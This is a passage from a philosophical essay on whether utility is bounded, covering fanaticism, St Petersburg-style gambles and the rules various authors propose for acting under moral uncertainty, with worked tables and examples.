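Each bet n after the first loses 3^(n−1) if the first tails comes on toss n − 1, and wins 3^n − 1 if it comes on toss n. Bets 1 and 2 each have an expected gain of 1/2, bet 3 has an expected gain of 1, and later bets are better still. It seems she should accept them all.

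| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total from all bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +2 | −3 | off | off | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +8 | −9 | off | −2 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | off | +26 | −27 | −2 |

The pattern continues, so she loses 2 units if the first tails comes on any later toss. If the coin never lands tails, she loses 1.

The scheme works only if utility is unbounded. From bet 2 onwards, she is half as likely to win a bet as to lose it, so she must stand to win more than twice what she risks. To guarantee a loss, she must also risk more on each bet than she could have won on the one before. The stakes therefore more than double each time, and if utility is bounded, she should soon refuse a bet.

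One reply is that nobody can make infinitely many bets. A bettor who stops after three has a 1/8 chance of gaining 25 units and otherwise loses 1 or 2. Her expected gain is 2, and there is nothing wrong with taking such a gamble. McGee grants that we make only finitely many choices, but thinks it would be surprising if rationality depended on that limit.

The reply is also less secure than it looks, because the agent could accept all the bets at once by signing a single contract. If the first tails came on toss n, only the first n + 1 bets would need settling, and the rest would be cancelled.

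But if she sees the whole contract, she can see that every possible result is a loss and decline to sign. To do so, she has to give up the principle that a set of favourable bets is always favourable as a whole, though she can keep it for finite sets. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* defends this restriction with the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − .... Grouped as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + ..., it becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., but grouped as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + ..., it becomes −1 − 1 − 1 − .... We conclude that the series has no sum and that regrouping it is a mistake, not that there must be a largest whole number. Similarly, McGee's bets look good if we add up the expected gains bet by bet, and bad if we add them up toss by toss.

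This diagnosis seems right, but it leaves her without a best choice. If she can accept any finite number of the bets, accepting one more always raises her expected gain, but accepting all of them guarantees a loss.

### A dominance principle

A short proof, much like an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, derives a contradiction from preferences alone, so the conflict doesn't depend on measuring utility with numbers. The proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles or that "better" is transitive.

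The proof needs a series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last. For someone who values happy years at a constant rate, these could be 1 year, 3 years, 9 years, 27 years and so on. Each is worse than a 50% chance of the next one and a 50% chance of nothing. The proof also needs the dominance principle that replacing every prize in a gamble with something better makes the gamble better, even if there are infinitely many prizes.

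Suppose a gamble pays nothing with probability 1/2, 1 year with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, 9 years with probability 1/16, and so on. We can improve every prize by replacing "nothing" with an even chance of 1 year or nothing, 1 year with an even chance of 3 years or nothing, 3 years with an even chance of 9 years or nothing, and so on.

| Prize | Chance before | Chance after the replacements |
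|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 (half the chance of every old prize) |
| 1 year | 1/4 | 1/4 (half the old chance of nothing) |
| 3 years | 1/8 | 1/8 (half the old chance of 1 year) |
| 9 years | 1/16 | 1/16 (half the old chance of 3 years) |

The new gamble is the same as the old one. Since we improved every prize, the dominance principle implies that the gamble is better than itself.

If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, even a weaker principle fails. Under this principle, a mixture of gambles that are each worse than nothing is itself worse than nothing, and a mixture of gambles that are each better than nothing is itself better. Suppose a gamble pays +1 with probability 1/2, −3 with probability 1/4, +9 with probability 1/8, −27 with probability 1/16, and so on. Pairing +1 with −3 contributes 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, pairing +9 with −27 contributes −9/16, and every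 later pair is also bad. We could instead leave +1 by itself, which is good, and pair −3 with +9, which contributes +3/8. Every later pair is then good too. The same gamble is a mixture of bad gambles and a mixture of good ones, so it would have to be both worse and better than nothing.

Goodsell keeps unbounded utility and weakens the principle. He argues that the version for infinitely many cases leads to inconsistency if utility is unbounded. His own theory changes the orthodox principles as little as possible, and he proves that it is consistent. An agent can still hold that improving each of *finitely* many prizes improves a gamble. She can also accept stochastic dominance, which doesn't rank either gamble in the table above the other because both give the same chances of the same prizes.

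It is difficult to say why the number of prizes should matter. The usual argument for dominance is that the agent would welcome the change whatever happened, and this seems just as true when infinitely many things might happen. But the replacements in the table leave her chance of every prize exactly as it was, so it is hard to see what she has gained. This makes the infinite version of the principle more doubtful than it first appears.

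### Finer infinite values

Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that a 50% chance of playing a St Petersburg game looks as good as playing it for certain only because we have used a crude kind of infinity. He objects that bounding utility makes people change their values even in finite cases, for instance by giving up the view that each new happy life adds the same amount of value. He thinks this change is premature if better mathematics can solve the problem.

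Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinite numbers as well as the ordinary ones. He represents each hyperreal by an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers, and writes ω for the one represented by 1, 2, 3, .... If the terms of one sequence are larger than those of another from some point onwards, the first sequence represents a larger number. The value of an infinite sum is the hyperreal represented by the sequence of its running totals, so 1 + 1 + 1 + ... equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + ... equals 2ω.

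To evaluate a gamble, Ord goes through the possible amounts of utility in order and adds what each contributes. In the St Petersburg game, only the amounts 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute, and each adds 1. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 and so on, and the Nth total is log₂ N, rounded down. The game is therefore worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is larger than any finite number but much smaller than ω.

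A 50% chance of playing the game is now worth exactly half as much as playing it for certain. Raising the prize for tails on the first toss from 2 years to 3 makes the game better by 1/2, as it should.

The method has some unresolved problems. Adding up the game toss by toss would give ω instead, so the value depends on the order of summation. Doubling every prize makes the game worth 2 units less than twice the original, though Ord suggests another way of summing that might correct this. For gambles like the one that alternates between gains and losses, neither "better than nothing" nor "worse than nothing" holds from some point onwards, and the answer depends on an arbitrary choice in constructing the hyperreals. Ord prefers to call such comparisons indeterminate.

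Ord also gives up the principle that a gamble can't be better than all of its possible outcomes. Imagine an endless future with a happy year in year 2, year 4, year 8, and so on. By Ord's method, this is worth the same as a ticket for the St Petersburg game. The agent should be willing to trade it for a ticket, although she knows that the ticket will give her only a finite number of happy years and that she will regret the trade. Ord admits that this is a drawback, but he points out that any finite value for the ticket would be too low, since some shortened version of the game would already be worth more. P7 also fails on his account, because it makes the original game and the improved one equally good.

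Continuity, in its usual form, fails too. On Ord's approach, any ordinary chance, however small, of a happy year every year forever is better than playing the St Petersburg game for certain. Ord accepts that his approach is fanatical in this sense, and notes that similar problems arise with large finite values. Aumann's gamble, for example, has two finite payoffs and a finite expectation, so finer infinite numbers don't affect it. Ord's best guess is that the answer to fanaticism lies in how much we can be morally required to do. Taking the long shot could be better even if refusing it isn't wrong.

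## Holding both hypotheses at once

Someone who finds some merit in the arguments on both sides will probably be certain of neither hypothesis. She may be fairly sure that value has a limit but still think there is some chance that it doesn't. If she averages over the two possibilities, the value function she acts on is unbounded, even though she thinks the true one is probably bounded.

### What averaging produces

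Suppose again that every happy life counts equally on the uncapped theory, while only the first K lives count on the capped one. If she has credence q in the uncapped theory and the first life is worth 1 on both, the average value of n lives is

(1 − q) × min(n, K) + q × n.

As with the apples, each life up to K adds 1 and each later one adds q. In the table, K is 1,000 and q is 0.01.

| Lives (n) | Capped theory | Uncapped theory | Combined function |
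|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,090 |
| 101,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,990 |

The combined function has no upper limit. For any number X above K, its value reaches X once there are (X − K)/q lives beyond the first K. A smaller q makes the line beyond K less steep but never flat. The function also has no upper limit if the capped theory levels off gradually, because each life still adds at least q. A different common scale would change how steep the line is before K relative to after K, but no fixed scale would make it flat after K.

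An agent who maximises the expectation of this function is therefore a fanatic, however small q is. The devil's trades, each offering ten times the years at a slightly lower probability, illustrate this. An agent who was certain that her utility levels off at 1,000 years stopped after four trades. Suppose she now has a credence of one in a million that the value of additional years has no upper limit.

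| Trades made | Expected utility if certain of the limit | With a one-in-a-million doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 995.96 | 995.97 |
| 5 | 995.01 | 995.11 |
| 6 | 994.01 | 995.01 |
| 7 | 993.02 | 1,002.95 |
| 8 | 992.03 | 1,091.23 |

If she considers only one trade at a time, she still stops after the fourth. But if she knows which trades are coming, she prefers the seventh ticket to the fourth, and each ticket after the seventh is better than the one before. So she should make all 50,000 trades, even though she will then almost certainly die that night.

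### The same result without a common scale

Beckstead and Thomas show that this result doesn't depend on a common scale, which the theories' rankings don't fix. They assume that each theory ranks simple prospects by expected utility, and that the agent does too. They also make a Pareto assumption about theories rather than people. If every theory in which she has some credence ranks one option at least as high as another, she should not prefer the second. If one of those theories also ranks the first strictly higher, she should strictly prefer the first.

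With a hard cap, the Pareto assumption alone lets the uncapped theory decide between options that are certain to reach the cap. Suppose the cap is 1,000 lives. The agent can create 2,000 lives for sure, or create 1,000 for sure with a one-in-a-million chance of making it 2 billion instead. On the capped theory, the options are equally good, because each is certain to reach the cap. On the uncapped theory, the gamble is better, with an expected total of just under 3,000 lives. So, by the Pareto assumption, she should gamble, even if her credence in the uncapped theory is one in a googol. This argument doesn't weight the theories by her credences or compare their units.

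When the capped theory levels off gradually, it always has some preference of its own, and the proof needs a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi used it to combine different people's preferences into one social ranking, and Beckstead and Thomas apply it to theories instead of people. The agent's utility function is then a sum of the theories' utility functions, each multiplied by a positive number that need not be her credence in that theory. If one of these functions is unbounded above, so is the sum, unless another theory counts the same goods as bad and happens to cancel it out.

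They add that one could reasonably take this as an objection to using expected utility theory for uncertainty about value. The argument also fails if the agent finds enough pairs of options impossible to compare.

### The conclusion that bounding protects nobody

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't find the result surprising. He argues that we can't dismiss something that may be infinitely important just because it may also not be very important. On this view, the reasons for bounding utility can lower a person's credence in unbounded utility, but they can't stop her from having to favor long shots unless they lower that credence to zero.

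The consequences can be strange. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our distant descendants must divide their resources between building an extremely good but finite utopia and looking for a way to achieve an infinite payoff. The descendants are very confident, and in fact right, that no infinite payoff is possible. If they are fanatical about finite goods, they will still find it hard to stop the research, because if a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than the utopia, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better still. They would probably spend nearly everything on the research and continue even as the evidence against an infinite payoff grew, because they might never become completely certain that it was impossible.

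The effect on present choices may be much smaller. Whatever helps future generations survive and flourish is probably good even if we count only finite value, and it also gives them the best chance of finding an infinite payoff if there is one. The reasons for those choices would change, however. The main reason not to smoke, for example, would be that a non-smoker is more likely to be alive when someone discovers how to give people infinite value.

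### The charge that the argument undermines itself

One can also draw the opposite conclusion from the combined function. The argument relies on expected utility theory to justify averaging and arrives at an unbounded function. But Savage's axioms for that theory imply that utility is bounded, so the conclusion seems to undermine the argument for it.

Harsanyi's theorem is one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism. The online essay *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* argues that the usual defences of the theorem's axioms work just as well for gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, where they count against unbounded utility. The essay is about adding up people's welfare without limit, but its objection also applies to Beckstead and Thomas's argument, which uses the same theorem to combine theories.

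The essay supports the charge with a story adapted from the philosophers Jeffrey Sanford Russell and Yoaav Isaacs. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game, with prizes in happy years. A genie offers to tell her which prize it will win, and will pester her until she listens or gives him $50. She knows that whatever prize he names, she will prefer a fresh ticket, as before, and pay him $100 for one. Listening will therefore leave her $100 poorer with a fresh ticket, while refusing will leave her only $50 poorer with an equally good one. So she pays $50 to avoid learning something true and harmless, although she could have listened for free and kept her ticket.

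An agent who is 99.9% sure that only the first 1,000 years count would do the same. Suppose she learns that her ticket will pay 1,048,576 years. On the combined function, these are worth about 2,048, but a fresh ticket has infinite expected value, so she would give up more than a million years for a ticket with an even chance of paying just 2. On the theory she almost fully believes, the payout she gives up is worth 1,000 years, the maximum, and the new ticket is worth only about 11 years.

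This is awkward, but it is a contradiction only if the agent must also accept the versions of the axioms that cover gambles with infinitely many outcomes. The combined function satisfies the axioms for gambles with finitely many outcomes, and averaging over two theories requires nothing more.

A comment on the online essay *Why I'm a fanatic* argues that someone who accepts fanaticism in finite cases should also accept it in infinite ones, because nearly every argument for the first also supports the second. Making an exception for infinite cases therefore weakens her case for fanaticism. The essay itself defends the exception. In a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, the manager can make space for a new guest by moving everyone along one room. We don't conclude that this works in ordinary hotels, and the essay attributes the odd results about unbounded utility to the same sort of mathematics.

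The comparison with the hotel is limited because every prize in the genie's game is finite. Only the range of possible prizes is infinite, and ordinary decisions can involve such a range too. But there are independent reasons to doubt some of the infinite principles. One of them implied, through a series of replacements that left every probability unchanged, that a gamble was better than itself.

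The agent might excuse paying the genie because nobody will ever meet a genie. *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* allows this reply but points out that it helps other views too. If foolish behaviour in far-fetched cases isn't decisive against an unbounded function, turning down the devil's fifth trade isn't decisive against a bounded one.

### How certain the axioms would have to be

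Even someone who gives the infinite versions of the axioms a credence of 99% has 1% left for the hypothesis that they are false and that utility may be unbounded. She can't dismiss this hypothesis as incoherent, since Goodsell has proved that a theory with unbounded utility and a weaker dominance principle is consistent. If she also averages over this doubt, the unbounded hypothesis re-enters the average with a lower credence, and the combined utility function is again unbounded.

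She also can't raise her confidence in the axioms by pointing out that they imply a limit. *Utility need not be bounded*, an online post, notes that anyone who prefers Savage's axioms for that reason needs some other ground for believing in the limit, or the argument is circular. The genie's offer may supply such a ground, though not certainty, since paying to avoid harmless information looks foolish whatever one thinks about limits.

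Perhaps the charge doesn't require certainty. Someone who is 99% sure that rational preferences are transitive doesn't set out to make one preference in a hundred intransitive. She follows transitivity as a rule and doesn't weigh it against its rivals. A defender of bounded utility could treat the infinite axioms the same way. But then she has to explain why doubts about the value of a life should affect what she does when doubts about the axioms shouldn't. The opposing side has to explain why it weighs every doubt except doubts about the weighing itself.

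### Bounding what is left after averaging

Another proposal keeps the averaging. If an agent is unsure which utility function is hers, the average of the candidates is itself a utility function, and the proposal requires that function to be bounded. Suppose she gives probability 0.9 to a limit of 1,000 and 0.1 to a limit of a million. If the two functions are scaled so that the first unit of value counts equally in both, the average can't exceed 900 + 100,000 = 100,900. A mugger can exploit her doubt by promising more, but only until the average nears that limit.

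This works for doubts about where the limit is, provided that her credence falls fast enough as the possible limits rise. It fails if she gives any positive credence to a candidate that has no limit. A supporter can reply that someone whose average turns out to be unbounded never had bounded utility. That is a reasonable reply about a person's own preferences, if these are whatever guides her choices in the end. It is less convincing about morality, because total welfarism is either true or false, and wanting to be safe from muggers is no reason to give it a credence of zero.

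If she keeps some credence in total welfarism but still insists on a bounded average, she has to violate the Pareto assumption. In some choice like the one between 2,000 lives and a small chance of 2 billion, she will turn down an option that the uncapped theory ranks higher and the capped theory ranks as equal to the alternative.

### Baker's bounded utility of choiceworthiness

Baker considers a proposal that limits how much a theory's stakes can influence a decision, without changing the agent's credence in any theory. The agent first assigns each option a number, x, for how choiceworthy it is according to each theory. She then converts each x into a utility with the tanh curve described earlier, 100 × tanh(x/100), and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The curve represents aversion to risk, so she doesn't have to believe that value itself levels off.

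In his example, the agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate moral theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one. Each theory favours a different option.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate option: choiceworthiness | 10 | 5 | 10.00 |
| Fanatical option: choiceworthiness | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15.00 |
| Moderate option: utility | 9.97 | 5.00 | 9.97 |
| Fanatical option: utility | 5.00 | 100 | 5.00 |

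She should take the fanatical option if she maximizes expected choiceworthiness, because the fanatical theory adds 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 to that option's total. After the conversion, the theory adds only 0.00001 × 100 = 0.001, so the moderate option easily has the higher total. This remains true if the million is replaced with an infinite amount, since the utility of an infinite amount is still 100.

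Without the curve, she should take the fanatical option once her credence in the fanatical theory passes five in a million. The curve raises that threshold to about 5%, however high the stakes. Above it, she should still take the fanatical option.

Another limitation of the curve is that it reduces the influence of fanatical theories but not of improbable outcomes. It applies to a theory's overall rating of an option, and on total welfarism as Baker describes it, that rating is already an expected value. Suppose someone is certain of total welfarism and can either save ten lives for sure or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion. The options rate 10 and 1,000, which the curve turns into utilities of 9.97 and 100, so she still takes the long shot.

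She could instead apply the curve to each possible outcome before averaging over the facts. The trillion lives would then have a utility of 100 at a probability of one in a billion, and she would save the ten. But her utility would be bounded in the ordinary sense, so she would violate the Pareto assumption again. The version that uses overall ratings satisfies that assumption, because a higher rating from any theory always raises an option's total. It avoids Beckstead and Thomas's result because her choices among risky prospects no longer fit expected utility theory.

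### Doubt about the rule

Baker's first objection to the curve was that it can hide large differences in stakes. His second is that the agent should doubt the curve itself. If she takes moral uncertainty seriously, she has similar reasons to be unsure whether risk aversion is appropriate here and, if so, how much. She then has some credence in both the plain rule, which maximises expected choiceworthiness, and the curved rule. The moderate option scores 10 under the plain rule and 9.97 under the curved rule, while the fanatical option scores 15 under the plain rule and 5 under the curved rule.

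She could average again, this time over the two rules. The fanatical option gains 5 on the plain rule and loses 4.97 on the curved one, so she should then take it if her credence in the plain rule is above about one half. If the fanatical theory's million becomes a trillion, the gain on the plain rule rises to about 10 million, while the loss on the curved rule hardly changes. A credence of about one in two million in the plain rule is then enough. If the stakes are infinite, any positive credence is enough.

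Baker doesn't say that she should average in this way, because no accepted theory covers doubts about how to handle moral doubts. He argues that anyone who recommends the curve is telling her to disregard the plain rule even when far more is at stake according to that rule, and must give a reason. He notes that MacAskill and colleagues have argued for weighing stakes in a similar dispute between causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, and evidential decision theory, which judges it by what it would be evidence for. They argue that in some cases where much more is at stake according to the evidential theory, one should follow it even if one thinks the causal theory considerably more likely.

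The averaging also needs a common unit for the two rules. The figures above assume that a small amount of choiceworthiness counts equally on both. Multiplying every utility on the curved rule by 1,000 wouldn't change how that rule ranks options, but in the original example it would raise the credence needed in the plain rule from about one half to 99.9%. As with capped and uncapped theories, though, the plain rule would still determine the result once the stakes were large enough, whatever fixed multiplier was used.

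She could protect herself again by applying the same curve to the rules' ratings. With the stakes at a trillion, she would then need a credence of about 5% in the plain rule before taking the fanatical option. But she may doubt this second use of the curve as much as the first, and average over that doubt too. Her choice then depends on whether the last rule she applies is plain or curved, even though the moral theories are the same at every level, and she has no obvious reason to stop at any particular level.

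### Where the doubts could stop

One place to stop is to deny that doubts about decision theory call for any further rule. Baker calls this "hard externalism" about decision theory. On this view, an agent who is unsure which decision theory is true ought simply to follow the true one, and if she doesn't know which that is, so much the worse for her. To defend the curve in this way, one would have to show four things:

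- What a person should do under moral uncertainty is a question of practical rationality.
- The same decision theory governs moral and factual uncertainty.
- The true decision theory is not fanatical.
- Hard externalism is true of decision theory but false of morality.

The last is the hardest to justify. If a person who doesn't know the moral truth deserves a rule that takes account of her doubts, it is unclear why someone who doesn't know the true decision theory shouldn't get one too. A defender can say that guidance has to take something as given, and that a rule for choosing is a more natural starting point than a theory of what is good. Even so, hard externalism favours neither the plain rule nor the curved one. If the true decision theory is fanatical, she ought to take the long shot, however confident she is in the curved rule.

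The agent could instead accept the regress and let her doubts count at every level. If she averages without a curve each time, a large enough prize will determine her choice, and she might as well have accepted fanaticism at the start. According to Baker, finding out which high-stakes moral theories are most plausible would then become a top priority. The search would lead to theories with ever larger infinities, and eventually out of philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism. She would then have to live by whichever theory ranked highest, or keep acting against her own judgement.

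He grants that these consequences don't prove the plain rule false, but he counts them against it because some rival accounts of moral uncertainty never take an expectation across theories and so avoid the problem.

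## Decision rules that limit the pull of the uncapped hypothesis

An agent who averages over moral theories on a fixed scale will follow the uncapped theory once the prize is large enough, however little credence she gives it. Other rules change the scale, leave something out of the average, or don't average at all. We can compare these rules using the earlier choice between 10^14 happy lives for sure and a 1% chance of 10^18, where value may be capped at 10^14 lives. If the first life is worth the same on both theories, an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness gambles once her credence q in the uncapped theory exceeds 1/101.

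### Giving every theory the same spread

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, start from a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories in which an agent has equal credence should have equal influence over what she does. They prefer to achieve this using variance, a measure of how widely values are spread around their average. The agent rescales each theory's values to have a variance of 1, then maximises expected choiceworthiness.

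With only two options, this gives the same result as Lockhart's rule of equal stakes. The agent should gamble if q is above 1/2, and raising the prize from 10^18 lives to 10^30 makes no difference.

The case for equalizing variances starts from the fact that a theory has no influence on any decision if it rates every option the same. If we treat a theory's ratings as the coordinates of a point, we can measure the theory's influence by its straight-line distance from the nearest theory that rates every option the same. Making these distances equal across theories is the same as making the variances of their ratings equal.

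Other measures of distance lead to other rules. One of them sets the distance between the best and worst options to be the same for every theory, but it treats some bounded theories badly. Suppose Sophie is 99% sure of a utilitarianism on which value can't go above ten billion happy lives or below ten billion lives of agony, and gives the other 1% of her credence to an absolute ban on lying. If both theories have the same range over all the options she might ever face, she must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family. Equalising variance instead gives the utilitarian theory more influence, because nearly all her options lie far from its two extremes.

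An agent who normalises separately in each choice can make cyclic choices. Suppose she has credence 0.4 in a theory that ranks three options C, B, A from best to worst, 0.3 in one that ranks them A, C, B, and 0.3 in one that ranks them B, A, C. With two options, the rule picks the one that more of her credence favours. She therefore chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C.

For this reason, among others, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to equalise the average variance over all the choices she might face. The size of a prize then matters again, but only relative to other prizes. Suppose she is equally likely to face the choice above or a similar one with a prize of 10^20 lives. Most of the uncapped theory's variance comes from the larger prize, so scaling that theory down to match the capped theory's variance leaves the smaller prize with little weight. She should gamble for 10^18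 lives only if q is above about 0.99, but for 10^20 lives if q is above about 0.41.

This version fails if the possible stakes grow too fast. Suppose the agent thinks the stakes on the uncapped theory could double any number of times, and that each doubling is half as likely as the one before. The average of the squared stakes is then infinite, and so is the variance, so no positive multiplier can reduce it to 1. Multiplying by zero would make all her options equal on that theory, which would then have no influence even if she were 99% sure of it. To keep the variance finite, the probabilities must fall by more than a factor of four each time the stakes double.

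Baker objects that normalisation ignores how much is at stake. He imagines someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's extremely demanding view of what we owe to people in need and in Dudeism, a religion that advises everyone to take it easy and is modelled on a character in the film *The Big Lebowski*. After normalisation, the two outlooks get equal weight in deciding how she uses her time and money, although far more seems to be at stake if Singer is right.

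The same insensitivity can also favour the uncapped theory. Suppose the prize in the original choice is only 1.01 × 10^16 lives. The gamble is then 1% better than the sure thing on the uncapped theory and 99% worse on the capped one. If the agent normalises within that choice and her q is 0.51, she should gamble.

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider the similar complaint that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If little is at stake on some theory, we should presumably represent it that way. They disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal influence has any bearing on how the theories really compare. But they think it could guide an agent who believes there is no true comparison, or who thinks the true one would make every choice depend on a barely credible theory.

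### Leaving out theories one knows to be false

Knowledge-first decision theory, which Baker also examines, allows an agent to ignore any possibility she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is above zero. She plausibly knows Pascal's mugger has no magical powers, so she can keep her wallet. Likewise, if she knows the uncapped theory is false, she should keep the 10^14 lives whatever the prize. If she doesn't know this, she averages as before.

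Baker replies that we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Some theories absolutely forbid acts such as murder, and he thinks it would be overconfident to claim to know that all of them are false, because Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended such views. Longtermism holds that many present choices are enormously important because of their effects on countless future people. It arguably follows from total welfarism, an uncapped theory that we also don't know to be false.

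He adds ordinary theories with their stakes amplified. The hypothesis that the mugger is lying explains what we observe better than the mugger's story does. But an amplified theory gives the same verdicts as the original for the same reasons and is just as simple, so we have little except raw intuition for judging which of the two is true.

Another of his arguments concerns what knowledge requires. Suppose you glance into a hall that contains exactly fifty people and judge that there are at least fifty. You are right, but you would probably have made the same judgement if there had been forty-nine, so you didn't know. Similarly, suppose a theory counts as fanatical once someone amplifies it k times. If you reject the version amplified exactly k times because it is fanatical, you would probably also have rejected one amplified very slightly less, wrongly thinking that it was fanatical too.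 So you don't know that the version amplified k times is false.

This argument works only near the boundary. Someone who glances into the hall may well know that it contains more than ten people, and an agent may similarly know that a version amplified 10^100 times is false. But excluding extreme amplifications doesn't exclude total welfarism, on which the stakes can be arbitrarily high without any amplification. Baker's point about longtermism is therefore the more serious one for an agent unsure whether value has a limit.

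### Trimming extreme ratings

An agent could leave out the most extreme ratings instead of judging which theories are false. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* illustrates this with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50% chance that four people are in the left-hand room. The robot has credence 0.99 in a utilitarian theory and 0.01 in a deontological theory that imposes a very strong duty to save anyone the robot finds in immediate danger.

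| | Utilitarian theory (0.99) | Deontological theory (0.01) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

If the robot maximises expected choiceworthiness, it goes right, although it is 99% sure that it should go left.

A trimmed average avoids this. For each option, the robot orders the theories from lowest rating to highest. It drops theories from each end, up to a share k of its total credence, and averages the rest. With k at 0.1, the deontological theory drops out and the robot goes left. Trimming as much as possible leaves the median, the rating with at most half the credence above it and at most half below.

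The paper calls a rule k-fanatical if, whatever theories and options an agent starts with, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would determine the whole ranking, against the verdict of the original ones. It proves the following:

- Maximising expected choiceworthiness is k-fanatical for every k above zero. So is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose lowest rating is highest, since an added theory can take control by giving the lowest ratings.
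- An average that trims a share k is not fanatical for added credences up to k, but it is for any larger share.
- Choosing the option with the highest median is not fanatical for any added credence below one half.

In the choice about lives, an agent who trims a tenth should keep the sure thing if q is 0.1 or less, however large the prize. If q is 0.101, she trims nothing, so she should gamble if the first life is worth the same on both theories. If she uses the median, she should gamble only if q is above 0.5.

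The result about the median shows only that a low-credence theory can't *always* take over. The proof relies on a single case, an agent who starts out certain of one theory. When credence is more divided, a theory with very little credence can still determine the choice.

| Theory | Credence | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0.49 | 10 | 20 |
| Pessimistic | 0.49 | −20 | −10 |
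| Neutral | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Median rating | | 1 | 0 |

Here the agent should choose A, although theories with 98% of her credence rate B 10 points higher. The neutral theory determines the choice because its ratings always fall in the middle.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* acknowledges a different drawback of the median, which is that once one theory has more than half the agent's credence, the other theories have no effect on the result, however high the stakes they imply. The paper therefore leans towards a compromise that trims a moderate share, but this brings back the sudden change at k.

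### Ignoring tiny probabilities

An agent could also keep all the theories but ignore any sufficiently improbable result, such as anything less likely than one in a million. This rule doesn't affect the choice between 10^14 lives for certain and a 1% chance of 10^18. If q is her credence in the uncapped theory, her chance of a prize that counts in full is q/100, which falls below one in a million only when q is so low that she would keep the sure thing anyway. But if the gamble had a one-in-ten-million chance of working, she would refuse it however large the prize, even if she were certain of the uncapped theory.

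Shrinking small probabilities doesn't stop larger prizes from mattering unless the agent treats some probabilities as zero. On Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which Baker discusses, a cautious agent might square the probability of getting at least a given amount of value. A coin toss for 10 units is then worth 2.5 to her instead of 5. If the first life is worth the same on both theories, she should refuse the gamble for 10^18 lives at any q below 1. But she should gamble for 10^20 lives if q is above about 0.1, and for 10^24 if q is above about 0.001.

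Any threshold for ignoring small probabilities looks arbitrary, and risks just below it can add up. Baker cites an objection by Yoaav Isaacs that an agent following such a rule treats a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as simply a penny. With a threshold of one in a million, she would accept a penny for a one-in-two-million risk of catastrophe. After a million such deals, she would have $10,000 and would have faced a 39% chance of catastrophe. She could avoid this by evaluating all the deals together, but then whether a risk counts depends on how she groups her choices.

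Baker attributes to Kosonen the argument that ignoring tiny probabilities either violates dominance or exposes the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave her worse off. For example, a rule violates dominance if it gives a plan no credit for an extra one-in-two-million chance of saving a million lives, since the extra chance can only make things better.

1. The agent holds a ticket. If a coin lands heads, the ticket will give her a one-in-a-million chance of something worth $1 billion to her. Her overall chance is one in two million, which she ignores, so she pays $1 to exchange the ticket for a promise of $100 on heads.
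2. If the coin lands tails, she gets nothing and has lost $1.
3. If it lands heads, the old ticket now offers a one-in-a-million chance, which she no longer ignores. She values it at $1,000, so she gives up the $100 and pays another $1 to get it back.

Either way, she would have been better off not trading. She could avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it, but then after heads she would have to keep the $100 while thinking the ticket was worth ten times as much.

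### Following the most credible theory

The simplest way to avoid averaging is to act on whichever theory one finds most likely. If the agent considers only the capped and uncapped theories, she should gamble when q is above one half. The size of the prize again makes no difference, and Hedden points out that ignoring the stakes can leave out a great deal. If someone is 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it is monstrous, the rule still requires her to do it.

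The verdict also depends on how one counts theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine someone who is 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true but divides that credence equally among ten versions, so each gets 9%. She gives the other 10% to egoism, the view that she should act only in her own interest. Egoism is then her most credible single theory, so she must follow it even when all ten versions of utilitarianism forbid what it recommends.

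This problem is especially serious when the agent is uncertain about the limit on value. Suppose she has a credence of 10% that there is no cap and 90% that there is one, divided equally among twenty possible caps between 10^14 and 10^15 lives. The sure thing is better under every one of those caps, but each has a credence of only 4.5%. If each cap counts as a separate theory, the uncapped theory has the highest credence and she should gamble, whereas she should keep the sure thing if all the capped theories count as one. Dividing the capped theory finely enough can make even a tiny credence in the uncapped theory her largest.

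She could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This rule adds up the credences of all the theories that favour the sure thing, so it doesn't matter how she divides those theories. But it still ignores how much better or worse the options are.

### Parliaments and bargains

Newberry and Ord propose that an agent should do what an imaginary parliament would decide. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and then vote. In an earlier account, Bostrom (2009) called the idea a metaphor that was not exactly correct but seemed to point in the right direction.

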